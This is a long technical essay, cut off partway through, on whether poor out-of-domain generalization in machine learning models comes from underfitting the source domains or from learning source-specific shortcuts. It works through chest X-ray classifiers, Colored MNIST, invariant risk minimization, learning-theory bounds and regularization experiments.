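# Underfitting and overfitting the source domain as explanations of poor out-of-domain generalization

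## The two explanations and what each predicts

Out-of-domain generalization is a model's performance on data from a different source than its training data. It tends to be worse than the model's performance on new data from the same source, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, a classifier that works well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans may do much worse at another hospital. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that the model overfits the source domain, learning patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. The other is that the model underfits the source domain, failing to adequately learn patterns that would have carried over. The difference matters in practice because a measure that reduces overfitting can also cause underfitting.

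### Source and target domains

A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. A model is trained on data from one or more source domains and tested on a target domain, which supplies no training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image-classification model on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital (the source domains), and tested it on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University network (the target domain). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two source systems and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

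Part of the reason is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so anything in an image that identifies the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled source data. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the source images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Lung tissue that looks diseased is a *core feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in both source and target domains. The token is a *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, because it predicts the label only in the source domains.

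The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates how much the shortcut hurt performance at Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, where knowing the hospital is no help. Its Indiana score looks normal next to those figures, so the shortcut may only have inflated the pooled source score. A second experiment tests more directly whether the shortcut lowers the Indiana score. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With 5% prevalence at both, the network scored 0.739 on source data and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on source data and 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but all four unbalanced groups produced a lower Indiana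 score than the balanced one.

The network learned by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary method. Given $n$ training examples pooled from all source domains, ERM selects the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Nothing in the formula records which domain an example came from.

*Domain generalization* is the task of training on several source domains to do well on unseen ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) formulates the task so that the learner gets labelled data from each source domain and nothing from the target, not even unlabelled inputs. (With unlabelled target inputs, the task becomes domain adaptation.) *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, states explicitly that source and target share the same set of possible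 labels. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes a typical example, in which a model must predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and the test patches come from hospitals absent from the training set. Hospitals stain their slides differently, which seems to be the main change between domains. Without target data, any method has to assume that something stays the same across domains, and methods differ in what they assume that is.

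### Three measurements

Three error rates distinguish the ways a model can go wrong: error on the training examples, error on held-out examples from the source domains (source error), and error on the target domain (target error).

| Condition | Training error | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical overfitting | low | high | high |
| Source-domain overfitting | low | low | high |
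| Source-domain underfitting | high | high | high |
| Successful transfer | low | low | low |

*Classical overfitting* means that a model has fitted the particular examples in its training set, including their accidental features. It appears as a gap between training error and source error. Zech and colleagues used a standard safeguard, stopping training once performance on a separate set of source images stopped improving. They note that failure at a new hospital is a different phenomenon.

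*Source-domain overfitting* is reliance on patterns that predict the label in the source domains, even on held-out source data, but not in the target. The name can mislead because overfitting usually means fitting accidents of sampling, whereas the link between Mount Sinai's tokens and pneumonia would have persisted in a million more X-rays from the same two systems.

*Source-domain underfitting* is the failure to learn transferable patterns that the source data contain. Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022), in *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, attribute it to inadequacies in a model's capacity or training procedure. Source error is high only relative to the lowest achievable error. If noisy labels mean that no rule based on core features can have an error below 15%, a model with 15% source error has not underfitted. Researchers rarely know the lowest achievable error, so in practice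 they compare the model with a larger or better-trained one. This comparison can show that the model failed to learn some patterns, but it cannot by itself show that those patterns were transferable.

Held-out source data can reveal classical overfitting and, given a reference point, underfitting, but not source-domain overfitting, because a shortcut works as well on held-out source examples as on the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. No amount of data with the original arrangement can distinguish between three rules that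 all succeed on it: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller).

This affects how people choose models as well as how they judge them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that selecting the model with the best held-out source accuracy assumes that source and target follow similar distributions. They describe the alternative of holding out each source domain in turn, but this can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut behaves differently in at least one source domain.

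### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and two usable features, a core feature and a shortcut, which are independent given the label. The core feature matches the label 85% of the time in both the source and target domains. The shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in the source domain and 10% of the time in the target domain.

When the two features indicate the same label, following either one gives the same prediction. They conflict on 18.5% of source inputs. The shortcut is right and the core feature wrong on 14.25% of all source inputs (0.95 × 0.15), and the core feature is right and the shortcut wrong on 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). Following the shortcut in every conflict is therefore correct about three times in four. The best possible source classifier follows the shortcut on every input, which gives 95% accuracy in the source and 10% in the target. A rule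 that uses only the core feature is 85% accurate in both.

A third model has learned too little. It can read the core feature on 70% of inputs, regardless of label or domain, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 74.5%, in both domains. A fourth model reads the core feature on the same 70% and uses the shortcut on the other 30%.

| Rule | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
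|---|---|---|
| Core feature on 70% of inputs, guess on the rest | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Core feature on all inputs | 85% | 85% |
| Core feature on 70% of inputs, shortcut on the rest | 88% | 62.5% |
| Shortcut on all inputs | 95% | 10% |

Fitting the source better raises target accuracy up to a point and then lowers it sharply. As source accuracy rises from 74.5% to 85%, target accuracy rises by the same amount. Past 85%, the model can improve on the source only by classifying more inputs by the shortcut instead of the core feature, and each further point of source accuracy lowers target accuracy by 7.5 points. Source accuracy alone does not show where target accuracy starts to fall.

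The numbers are invented, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset of nearly this form. Colored MNIST asks whether a handwritten digit is below five. Random label flips hold the agreement between digit shape and label to 75%, while the colour of the digit agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the target. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. The same kind of network, given grayscale copies, reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% that the shape permits. It was thus able to learn the shape, and largely passed it over when colour was on offer. (Colour alone yields 85% on the pooled source domains, so the 87.4% suggests a little classical overfitting as well.)

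In both examples, the harm depends on the shortcut being the better predictor within the source. If the core feature in the worked example had agreed with the label 97% of the time, the best source classifier would have followed it, and fitting the source more closely would have improved target performance throughout. In the closing discussion of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues accept that when some available rule makes no errors in any domain, driving source error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, given data from enough domains. Tasks in which people label what they see in an image may come close to meeting this condition, but diagnosing pneumonia does not, because the diagnosis rests partly on information outside the image.

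A network can rely on a less predictive feature even when a more predictive core feature is available in the training data. Hermann et al. (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that networks trade off how well a feature predicts the label against its availability, roughly how easily a network can extract it. Linear models showed little of this bias toward easily extracted features, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

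### Rival predictions

The underfitting account predicts that larger models should have higher target accuracy as well as higher source accuracy, because more capacity should let them learn more of the core features. On the overfitting account, a larger model can exploit shortcuts more fully, so source accuracy should rise while target accuracy stalls or falls. This second prediction is less firm because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, a model with little capacity will rely on a shortcut if it is easier to represent than the core feature. A larger model could then do better on the target even if the overfitting account is right, so an improvement with size does not rule out shortcuts.

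*Longer training* separates the two explanations more clearly. If the cause is underfitting, target accuracy should keep improving as long as held-out source accuracy does. If the cause is a shortcut, target accuracy should at some point start to drop while held-out source accuracy is still rising, as in the lower rows of the worked example. A drop that begins only when held-out source accuracy also starts to fall is classical overfitting and favours neither explanation.

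*Stronger regularization* means a heavier penalty on complex solutions, or some other restraint on how closely a model fits its data. The underfitting account predicts that this will lower both source and target accuracy, while the overfitting account predicts that it will raise target accuracy, possibly while lowering source accuracy. But ordinary regularization favours simple rules, and the shortcut is often the simple rule, as when a green background is easier to recognize than a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues warn of this danger, so if ordinary regularization failed to improve target accuracy, that would not count heavily against their account.

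*Domain-invariant learning* is a more specific test. It adds a penalty or procedure to training to make the model rely on what the source domains share. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a reason to distrust it. ERM on the pooled photographs ignores this variation. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses it. The method seeks a representation (the features that a network computes from an input) for which the same classifier head (the final layer, which turns features into a prediction) is optimal in every source domain. On Colored MNIST, it lowered source accuracy to 70.8% and raised target accuracy to 66.9%, as the overfitting account predicts.

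The underfitting account predicts that such penalties help little and possibly do harm. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) explains that error on an unseen domain is at most the source error plus a term for the gap between domains. A penalty aimed at the gap can raise the source error, and the model may then do worse on both the source and unseen domains. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only among solutions that already minimize the source loss. This would protect against underfitting, but in the worked example it would leave the shortcut in place, because the shortcut rule is the one that minimizes source error.

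A disappointing result for an invariance method is hard to interpret. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) reports that explicit invariance objectives did not consistently improve generalization across recording conditions. The models may have had no harmful shortcuts to remove, or they may have had some and the penalties enforced the wrong kind of invariance. A more informative result would be that better source learning raises target accuracy and an added invariance penalty then reduces the gain.

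### How both can hold

A model may miss the core feature on some inputs and use a shortcut on the same inputs. The model in the third row of the worked example does this, and its accuracy is 88% in the source and 62.5% in the target. If training removed the shortcut and taught nothing in its place, target accuracy would rise to 74.5%. If the model also learned to use the core feature on the remaining inputs, target accuracy would rise to 85%. Of the 22.5 points recovered, 12 come from fixing the overfitting and 10.5 from fixing the underfitting. Source accuracy would fall from 88% to 85%, so the repaired model would look slightly worse to anyone who measured only source accuracy.

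Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion formally in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*. They prove that a model transfers optimally if it minimizes the source loss and its predictions do not change with the non-core properties of the input, provided that the target contains no core-feature values missing from the source. Neither condition is sufficient alone, because a model that ignores its input is invariant but useless, and a model that relies on a shortcut may also achieve low source loss. The proof assumes that the label depends only on the core features, so the two conditions do not conflict. They do conflict in the worked example, where the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) also allows for several faults at once, and splits target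 error into four parts, the first of which is underfitting of the training set.

Underfitting alone can produce a gap between source and target accuracy, so a gap does not show which explanation is right. Suppose the model that detects the core feature in 70% of source inputs is tested on a target domain with more difficult inputs, where it detects the feature in only 40%. Its accuracy falls from 74.5% in the source to 64% in the target, even though it uses no shortcut.

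Most of the literature has favoured the overfitting account, and domain-invariant learning rests on it. Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to networks' tendency to exploit spurious correlations. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) go further and describe ordinary training as leading unavoidably to such correlations, which seems too strong given how much depends on the relative reliability of the features. Sultan and colleagues take the opposing view that domain generalization is "first and foremost" a problem of reducing source domain underfitting. They built on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that carefully tuned ERM with large networks matched or beat specialized methods on image tasks. To test the idea, they improved how well question-answering models learned their source domains, choosing small models because these are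 more prone to underfit. They do not deny that shortcuts exist, and they call for testing on more tasks and datasets before drawing firm conclusions.

### Failures outside both accounts

Some failures come from neither overfitting nor underfitting the source domains, such as when the labelling rule changes and the same core features call for a different label in the target. This probably happened in the X-ray data. Mount Sinai images were labelled positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one at NIH or Indiana. The same image could therefore be positive in one domain and negative in another, and no model given only the image could label it correctly in both. A change in the labelling rule is narrower than what Zhang and colleagues call concept shift, which is any change in the probability of a label given the whole input. Concept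 shift also occurs when a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, even if the labelling rule stays fixed.

A model can also fail because the source data lack the information it needs. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. If some form of the disease appeared only among patients whom neither source hospital had imaged, a model could learn everything in its training data and still miss it. Zhang and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assumption, and Arjovsky and colleagues see no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect success on inputs outside the range the source domains cover.

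Finally, the target may be harder than the source. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification*, recordings with wind noise were difficult even for models trained on wind noise. Part of any drop on such a target comes from the recordings themselves, and comparing the model with one trained on the target gives a rough estimate of that part.

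## What learning theory says about fitting the source domains

Researchers have derived upper bounds on target error in terms of source error and a measure of how much the domains differ. These bounds are usually too loose to predict the target error of real networks, but they show which quantities the underfitting and overfitting explanations each depend on, and what must be true of the domains for a closer fit to the source to help.

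### Source error, divergence and joint error

The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns one source domain $S$, one target domain $T$, and a classifier $h$ chosen from a class $H$, such as all linear classifiers. If $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the source and target errors, then

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+d_H(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')\big].$$

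The divergence $d_H(S,T)$ is the largest difference between the source and target domains in how often two classifiers from $H$ disagree. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. By the definition of $d_H(S,T)$, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $d_H(S,T)$. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

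In the underfitting account, target error is high because the source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is high. A large $\lambda$ can also contribute, because a class that is too limited may contain no classifier that does well on both domains. In the overfitting account, the problem is a large divergence, because a shortcut that fails in the target agrees with the core feature much less often there than in the source.

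Suppose $H$ contains only two rules from the earlier worked example, the core feature (85% accurate in both domains) and the shortcut (95% accurate in the source and 10% in the target). They disagree on 18.5% of source inputs and 78% of target inputs, so the divergence is 0.595. The core rule has the lowest joint error, 0.30. The bound on target error is 0.945 for the shortcut, whose actual target error is 0.90, and 1.045 for the core rule, whose actual target error is 0.15.

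The bound is lower for the worse rule because the last two terms are the same for every member of $H$. Within a fixed class, the classifier with the lowest bound is therefore the one with the lowest source error. The bound can be lower for the core rule only if the class changes. If $H$ contains only the core rule, the divergence is zero and the bound falls to 0.45. Much domain-invariant learning is based on this reasoning and is designed to remove the shortcut from the representation before the classifier head can use it.

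Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, criticize an earlier version of the bound for counting classifiers' errors up to three times, which can push it above 1 even when the errors are moderate. Their alternative replaces some of those errors with the rate at which the best source classifier and the best target classifier disagree. In the worked example, their bound for the shortcut is 0.93, which is only slightly tighter and still lower than their bound for the core rule.

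A larger class can lower the source error and cannot raise $\lambda$, but the divergence stays the same or grows because there are more pairs of classifiers to compare. More capacity may therefore help or hurt, and the bound alone does not determine which. In domain generalization, nobody can calculate the bound in advance, because estimating the divergence requires unlabelled target inputs and estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, and neither is available during training.

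### When the model is too simple

Low capacity can cause errors on the target domain even when the labelling rule is the same everywhere and training data are unlimited. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this case in 2000 for *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. If the model class contains the true rule, ordinary training eventually finds it, whatever the source inputs look like. If the class is too simple to contain the true rule, training finds the best approximation for inputs that are common in the source, which may be poor for inputs that are common in the target.

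Suppose the true rule is $y=x^2$ and the model can only fit a straight line. Inputs lie between 0 and 2, with 90% below 1 in the source and 90% above 1 in the target. With unlimited source data, least squares gives the line $1.62x-0.44$, which has a mean squared error of 0.063 in the source and 0.260 in the target. The best line for the target, $2.38x-1.21$, has an error of 0.063 there. A model that could fit a parabola would have no error in either domain.

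The straight line does four times worse on the target even though it uses no shortcut, and more capacity would fix this. Shimodaira instead weighted each source example by how much more likely its input is in the target than in the source. This recovers the best target line without a richer model, but requires knowing how target inputs are distributed.

The underfitting account also has its clearest theoretical support under covariate shift. If no input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in the target as in the source, target error is at most $\rho$ times source error, so a model with no source error has no target error either. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) proves a finite-sample version. In its setting, if the model class contains a rule that makes no errors, enough data from a single source domain leads to low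 target error.

Whether low source error implies low target error depends mainly on two conditions. Every target input must be possible in the source, and the label must depend on the input in the same way in both domains. The shortcuts described so far violate the second condition, so low source error on such data does not guarantee low target error. In Colored MNIST, for example, a red digit of a given shape has a different probability of being labeled below five in the source than in the target.

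### A bound that counts domains

With several source domains, it becomes possible to treat the domains themselves as a sample. The original 2022 version of the paper by Gouk and colleagues, which had a different title, assumes that nature draws $n$ source domains independently from a population of domains and then draws $m$ examples from each. The target is another draw from the same population. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ over that population and $\hat L(f)$ its average loss on the $mn$ training examples. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

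$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+2R_{mn}(F)+2R_n(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It holds for every $f$ in the class $F$ at once, with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

$R_k(F)$ is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class on $k$ inputs, which measures how well predictors in the class can fit random labels. It is calculated by giving each input a random label of $+1$ or $-1$, finding the predictor whose outputs best match those labels, and averaging the quality of the match over many random labellings. It is near 1 for a class that can produce any labelling of the inputs, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as $k$ grows.

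The training loss $\hat L(f)$ is high if the model underfits. $R_{mn}(F)$ limits how far the model can overfit the particular examples, as in classical overfitting. $R_n(F)$, which is computed with one example from each domain, limits how far it can overfit the particular domains. The two square roots account for unlucky draws of examples and domains, respectively.

On this view, source-domain overfitting is classical overfitting with domains in place of examples. In the chest X-ray study, a model could exploit the difference in pneumonia rates between two hospital systems by recognizing which system an image came from. With a thousand source hospitals, it would have to memorize a thousand rates, and none of them would help at a new hospital. Adding images from the same hospitals increases only $m$, which shrinks the terms that contain $mn$ but not those that contain only $n$.

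However, the bound is vacuous for image benchmarks with three source domains, as they often have. For $n=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. The complexity term, $2R_3(F)$, is about 2, because a linear classifier on hundreds of features can usually fit any labeling of three images.

This bound is too loose to predict the error of any particular model, but it suggests that the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for new data from the source domains. The bound for a new domain has an extra complexity penalty, which shrinks only as the number of domains grows. With 1,000 examples per domain and complexity that falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the domain-level complexity term is about 32 times the example-level one. The conclusion is only a conjecture, because the model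 that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the error.

### Regularization experiments

The 2022 version tested the conjecture with linear classifiers trained on fixed features from DINO, a method of training image networks without labels. A single constant, $C$, controlled their complexity. Each classifier minimized its loss multiplied by $C$, plus the squared size of its weights, so a smaller $C$ meant stronger regularization. The researchers varied $C$ from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{10}$ on six benchmarks. In one condition, they trained and tested on all domains, using separate examples for the test. In the other, they left one domain out of training and tested on it, keeping the training and test sets the same size.

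In both conditions, accuracy rose and then fell as $C$ increased, because very strong regularization (small $C$) led to underfitting and very weak regularization (large $C$) led to overfitting. On every benchmark, accuracy peaked at a smaller $C$ on the left-out domain than on the seen domains. Between the two peaks, weakening the regularization improved accuracy on the seen domains but reduced it on the left-out one. Either underfitting or overfitting can therefore explain poor accuracy on a new domain, depending on the strength of regularization.

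The gap between the peaks is roughly what the overfitting account predicts, but the two curves come from models with different training data, since only the models in the first condition were trained on data from the target domain. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two ways of choosing $C$ for the same task. One holds out random examples from the source domains, and the other holds out whole source domains. The final test always used a further domain that played no part in choosing $C$.

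| Benchmark | Target accuracy, tuned on held-out domains | Target accuracy, tuned on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (animals at four camera sites) | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| SVIRO (interiors of ten car models) | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 80.4% | 80.5% |

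These results use the larger of two DINO networks. Across both networks and a test on rotated digits, choosing $C$ with held-out domains gave higher accuracy than choosing it with held-out examples in eight of eleven comparisons, and lower accuracy, by at most 0.2 points, in the other three. It also led to stronger regularization. The typical $C$ was about 250 times smaller on Terra Incognita but only slightly smaller on VLCS, which fits the lack of any difference in accuracy on VLCS.

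On Terra Incognita, results varied a lot around the average. Tuning on held-out domains raised accuracy from 36.6% to 51.6% at one camera site but lowered it from 47.2% to 44.4% at another. With only three source domains, each held-out domain is a sample of one, so the resulting choice of $C$ can be wrong for the target.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found no such advantage for held-out domains on DomainBed, their shared set of image benchmarks. The 2022 version attributes the difference to noise in their tuning, which used 20 random settings and three seeds for networks that are hard to tune. This is plausible, but the linear experiments do not establish it, because they leave out what makes networks hard to tune.

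A third experiment used two-layer networks trained on fixed features by ERM and seven domain generalization methods, with five random settings of each. The complexity of such a network is hard to control directly, so the researchers measured it after training, from the size of the weights and how far they had moved from their starting values. Target accuracy was related to measured complexity in much the same way for all the methods. A single ERM run, saved every 300 steps up to 15,000, covered a similar range of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy varying by about six points on PACS.

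If complexity explains most of the differences between methods, a penalty designed to enforce invariance may help or harm mainly by changing how closely the model fits the source domains. The evidence for this is correlational. Weights grow during training, so complexity in the ERM run is tied to training time, and other properties of the network also change over that time. These experiments also don't show which features the models used. A regularized classifier may have done better on new domains because it dropped a shortcut, or because it was less sensitive to noise in features that were useful in every domain.

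All three experiments also kept the features fixed and trained only a small model on top. This removes one way to underfit, learning poor features. Distillation experiments on small question-answering models, where the features do change, have favoured a closer fit to the source. The two findings are compatible if the question-answering models started closer to underfitting.

### Are domains independent draws?

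The bound applies only if the source and target domains are independent draws from one population. Hospitals may come close to this, but most benchmark domains do not, because researchers picked them to be different from one another. Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, are not a random sample from any obvious population.

A guarantee about the average target is little help in predicting accuracy on a target at the edge of the range, as the rotated digits show. The six domains are the angles 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, and the classifier trains on five of them and is tested on the sixth. With tuning on held-out domains, accuracy was between 76.9% and 79.9% when the target was one of the four middle angles, but 57.7% at 0° and 58.6% at 75°. The middle angles have source domains on both sides, while the two extremes require the model to extrapolate. Accuracy also varied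 by target on PACS, where the same procedure gave 97.1% on photos and 44.6% on sketches.

Colored MNIST departs further from the assumption that domains are drawn from one population, because the link between colour and label reverses in the target. If its three domains did come from one population, that population would have to include many such reversals, and two source domains would be too few to show this. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately built the target to break with the sources. The bound gives no reason to expect a simpler model to succeed there, and colour is in any case a simpler feature than shape.

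Even when the assumption holds, the bound concerns average performance over the population. If most hospitals had the same link between a scanner and a disease, the rule with the best average might use the scanner. Its failure at the few hospitals without that link would not be overfitting in this framework.

### What the revised version claims

In 2024 Gouk and colleagues revised the paper, giving it its present title and a stronger thesis. They now argue that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM in any of three settings: covariate shift alone, covariate shift with a limit on the distance between any two domains, and covariate shift where every input that is possible in one domain is possible in all. The main text no longer includes the regularization and complexity experiments.

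A method's *excess risk* is how much worse it does on average than the best predictor in the class. The argument compares an upper bound on ERM's excess risk with a lower bound on the excess risk of any method on the hardest problem in the setting. With covariate shift alone, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt{n}$, so no method can improve on ERM's rate in the worst case.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The hardest problems in the proof include populations in which each domain is a single input repeated. Seeing $n$ such domains is equivalent to seeing $n$ examples, so using the domain labels does not help. Real hospitals have more in common than these domains do, and a method that exploits what they share could do better. The upper and lower limits also match only in their rate. If complexity falls exactly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, the upper limit is still roughly ten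 times the lower one, which leaves room for improvements that would matter in practice.

The advice in the revised version also depends on the setting. When only covariate shift is known to hold, Gouk and colleagues recommend heavy regularization, which guards against overfitting. When all domains share the same possible inputs, they consider it crucial that the class contain a good approximation to the true rule, which guards against underfitting. Choosing between these recommendations requires knowledge about the domains that the training data may not provide.

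One of the revised formulas appears to be wrong. The new high-probability bound replaces the two square roots with a single one,

$$5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2mn}},$$

which vanishes as examples accumulate, even if there are only three domains. Consider a population with two equally common kinds of domain, and a class with a single classifier that is always right in one kind and always wrong in the other. A class with one member has no Rademacher complexity. One time in eight, all three source domains are of the favourable kind, and the training loss is zero. With 10,000 examples per domain and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then puts the average loss below 0.05, when it is actually 0.5. This happens 12.5% of the time, more than the 5% that the theorem permits. The results about average excess risk do not depend on this formula.

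Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, start from the revised bound and add a separate term for the randomness of the domains. Converted to $n$ domains, their calculation gives

$$\frac{2}{I\sqrt{K}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$I$ measures how similar the domains look in the model's representation, and $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the representation space. On a sphere, a smaller radius means a larger $K$. In their theorem, the penalty for having few domains depends on something that training can change, whereas the corresponding term in the 2022 bound is fixed by $n$ and $\delta$.

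The geometric argument does not make the bound informative for ordinary benchmarks. With three domains and $\delta=0.05$, the new term is about 2.2 when $I\sqrt{K}=1$, and it falls to 0.1 only when $I\sqrt{K}$ reaches about 22. If the loss cannot exceed 1, replacing one domain can change the average loss by at most $1/n$, and the geometric argument gives a tighter limit only when $I\sqrt{K}$ is above 2.8.

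Wang and colleagues tested the role of curvature by making a network place its representations on a set of spheres with adjustable radius. Smaller spheres usually reduced what they call the domain generalization error. Adding source domains usually reduced it too, in a comparison of one, two and three real domains and six artificial mixtures. Photos in PACS were an exception in both tests.

In the second test, however, they measured target error minus training error, which is also the difference that the bound concerns. This difference can shrink because the model does better on the target or because it does worse on the source. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* points to the same problem in existing benchmark results, where specialized methods usually had a smaller gap between source and target than ERM but also lower target accuracy. Forcing representations onto a small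 sphere could easily have the same effect, so a smaller gap alone does not show that curvature improves transfer.

### The shortest rule that fits

The bounds above include a penalty for complexity, which suggests choosing the simplest model that fits the source. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that preferring the simplest model can lead to learning a shortcut. They describe an idealized learner that considers every rule consistent with its training data and picks the one with the shortest description in bits.

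Choosing the shortest rule that fits the data works well within the source domain. If the true rule takes $b$ bits to describe and the learner has $N$ examples, its error on new source data is at most $(b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is about 0.7%. It holds even if the learner doesn't find the true rule, and any shorter rule that fits the data has an even lower bound on its source error.

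Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training data are all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings may be shorter than one that counts digits, and it classifies the training data perfectly, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. In another example, the learner must decide whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In the training data, points that are not opposite always lie on separate rings, so the learner can classify them correctly by checking only whether the points are connected.

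In these examples, the shortcut and the intended rule both fit the source perfectly, and the model learns the shortcut because it is simpler. In the worked example and in Colored MNIST, by contrast, the model learned the shortcut because it fitted the source better. The examples are also consistent with the result that zero source error implies zero target error under covariate shift, because that result requires every target input to be possible in the source, and a string of six digits was not.

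Yang and colleagues apply the argument to language models that solve a problem by breaking it into subproblems. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far, while a recursive model works on each subproblem in isolation and passes back only the answer. Suppose the ordinary model learns a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that the model must then fail on some subproblem it solved correctly in training when the surrounding text changes. They also ran six tests with small transformers in which something in the surrounding text revealed the answer during training. The ordinary model was at least 99.7% accurate on source data, but at most 14.7% accurate when the surrounding text no longer revealed the answer. The recursive model's accuracy stayed at or above 86%.

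The recursive model can also represent fewer rules, so in one sense less capacity helped here too. But the restriction removed particular information that the intended rule does not need. A general preference for simpler rules would not have removed it, so the gains from regularization in the linear experiments may not extend to tasks where, as Arjovsky and colleagues warned, the shortcut is the simpler rule.

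## Experiments with planted shortcuts

It is usually hard to tell which features a model has used from a real dataset, so researchers often add a shortcut themselves. They choose how strongly the added feature predicts the label in the source data, train a model, and test it on data where the feature is missing, random or reversed. If nothing else differs between the two datasets, any loss of accuracy comes from the added feature. Training the same kind of model without the feature shows how much it can learn from the core feature alone.

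### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Colored MNIST has this design. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random and then chose a colour that matched the resulting label most of the time. Because the colour was chosen after the flips, it carries information about them that the shape lacks, and a model has to use it to minimize source error. The same kind of network could learn the shape from grayscale copies, so this is a clear case of source-domain overfitting, but the design makes overfitting almost inevitable.

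In Waterbirds, the core feature is much more reliable. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and most landbirds against a forest. The exceptions include 56 images of a waterbird on land, out of 4,795 training images.

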